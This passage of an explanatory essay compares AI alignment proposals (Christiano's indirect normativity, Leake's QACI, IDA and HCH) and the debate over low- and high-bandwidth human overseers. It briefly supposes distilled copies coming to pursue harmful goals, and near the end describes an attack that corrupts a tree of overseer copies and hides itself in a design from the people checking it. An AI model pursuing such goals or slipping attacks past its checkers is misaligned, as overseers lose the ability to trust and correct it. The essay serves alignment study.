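In indirect normativity and QACI, the person sees the whole problem. Christiano proposed his version of indirect normativity in 2012, four years before HCH. The term, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a goal by describing a process that will choose it. Christiano begins with a mathematical definition of one person, for example as the simplest model that fits detailed recordings of that person's brain. He then imagines this person in a simulated environment with an enormously powerful computer and no deadline. The AI's goal is whatever the person finally writes down.

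Hugh could get further than a person can in one ordinary sitting because he wouldn't have to stop. He could spend ten years on mathematics and remember all of it when he turned to physics, so nobody would have to divide his work into days. He could also use the computer to test ideas by brute force or to run copies of himself as colleagues. But if he became obsessed with a bad idea in his second century, there would be no reset, and his mistake could end up in the goal.

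QACI, which the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake proposed in 2022, starts with a real event in which a person receives a file containing a question and, at the end of a fixed interval, saves a file containing an answer. The formal definition has to locate both files in a mathematical description of the world, replace the question with a different one, and determine what the answer file would then have contained. The original question can be meaningless, since it only marks the place where other questions go. Because the person sits in an ordinary room with ordinary equipment, the definition needs no separate model of a brain or a simulated environment. It does need a precise way to pick out two files among all the matter in the world, which is a hard problem.

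Hugh can use his answer to request another interval. If each interval is a week, he spends the week working on the problem and writing notes, which become the next question. A chain of 1,000 intervals gives about 19 years of work. He could also request several intervals at once and have a later one combine the results, as in HCH. If reading the notes takes two days of each week, only five are left for new work. Subjects that take Hugh more than a week to understand also remain a problem. QACI is therefore more like the relay of workers than like Hugh working for centuries. Its advantage is that every interval starts with the same Hugh, before boredom or an old misconception can affect him.

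The AI only has to estimate the result of either deliberation without anyone carrying it out, so a chain of a million weeks need not take more computation than a chain of ten. Even a poor estimate might rule out the worst actions, since Hugh is unlikely to conclude that everybody should die. Developers need a definition that picks out the right person and an AI that can reason about what that person would write, rather than thousands of year-long training examples.

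Indirect normativity also requires a way to train an AI to pursue the goal it specifies, whereas in IDA, amplification is itself the way the AI is trained. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano named this as the main difference between the two. He thought the right version of indirect normativity would in some sense reward an AI for keeping its users in control, but that this doesn't establish how an actual AI would behave. An AI that has to work out what Hugh would want could do harm while working that out, so its reasoning about the goal has to be safe as well.

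### Easy to imitate, or able to do the work

Units that are easy to imitate and check tend to do badly at the tasks for which people wanted a human. If the unit is a person handling one short message, developers can collect millions of examples and might be able to search the possible messages for attacks. A person who learns for a year can understand a new subject, but supplies only one example a year and can encounter more situations than anyone could test.

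Saunders described the same choice in terms of safety. If copies see a lot of information, the system may be competent but come to pursue harmful goals. If they see only a very restricted set of questions, the system may keep good intentions but lack the competence to do what the user needs. He didn't know whether any point in between gives enough of both.

Christiano expected a low-bandwidth overseer to be worse than a person at some tasks. He accepted this loss and hoped the system would make up for it by learning to use outside information. He also thought it possible to keep the high-bandwidth overseer and remove its weaknesses from the distilled model by other means, but considered this less likely to work. Hubinger, by contrast, thought the copies need to see large inputs and doubted that low-bandwidth oversight could do very much. He also preferred imitation to approval for safety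 reasons, because people can at least reason about what a tree of humans would do.

Wyeth's second proposal requires a more capable unit, a faithful copy of somebody who goes on learning. Yudkowsky also thought that people who live for years could do things one-day copies can't, but he didn't believe developers could train such imitations before somebody built a dangerous AI. Leake's proposal uses a capable person for the whole interval and avoids training a copy, but the AI must reason correctly about that person without ever simulating them.

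One commenter proposed combining the two kinds of overseer. Developers would use a tree of high-bandwidth copies only to design the low-bandwidth overseer, which would do all other tasks. Another commenter objected that an attack might corrupt the tree, which could then hide the same attack in its design and corrupt the people who checked the design. The proposal would still work if a tree of 10¹⁵ copies were large enough to produce a good design and small enough to avoid the attacks that a tree of 10²⁰ would probably encounter.
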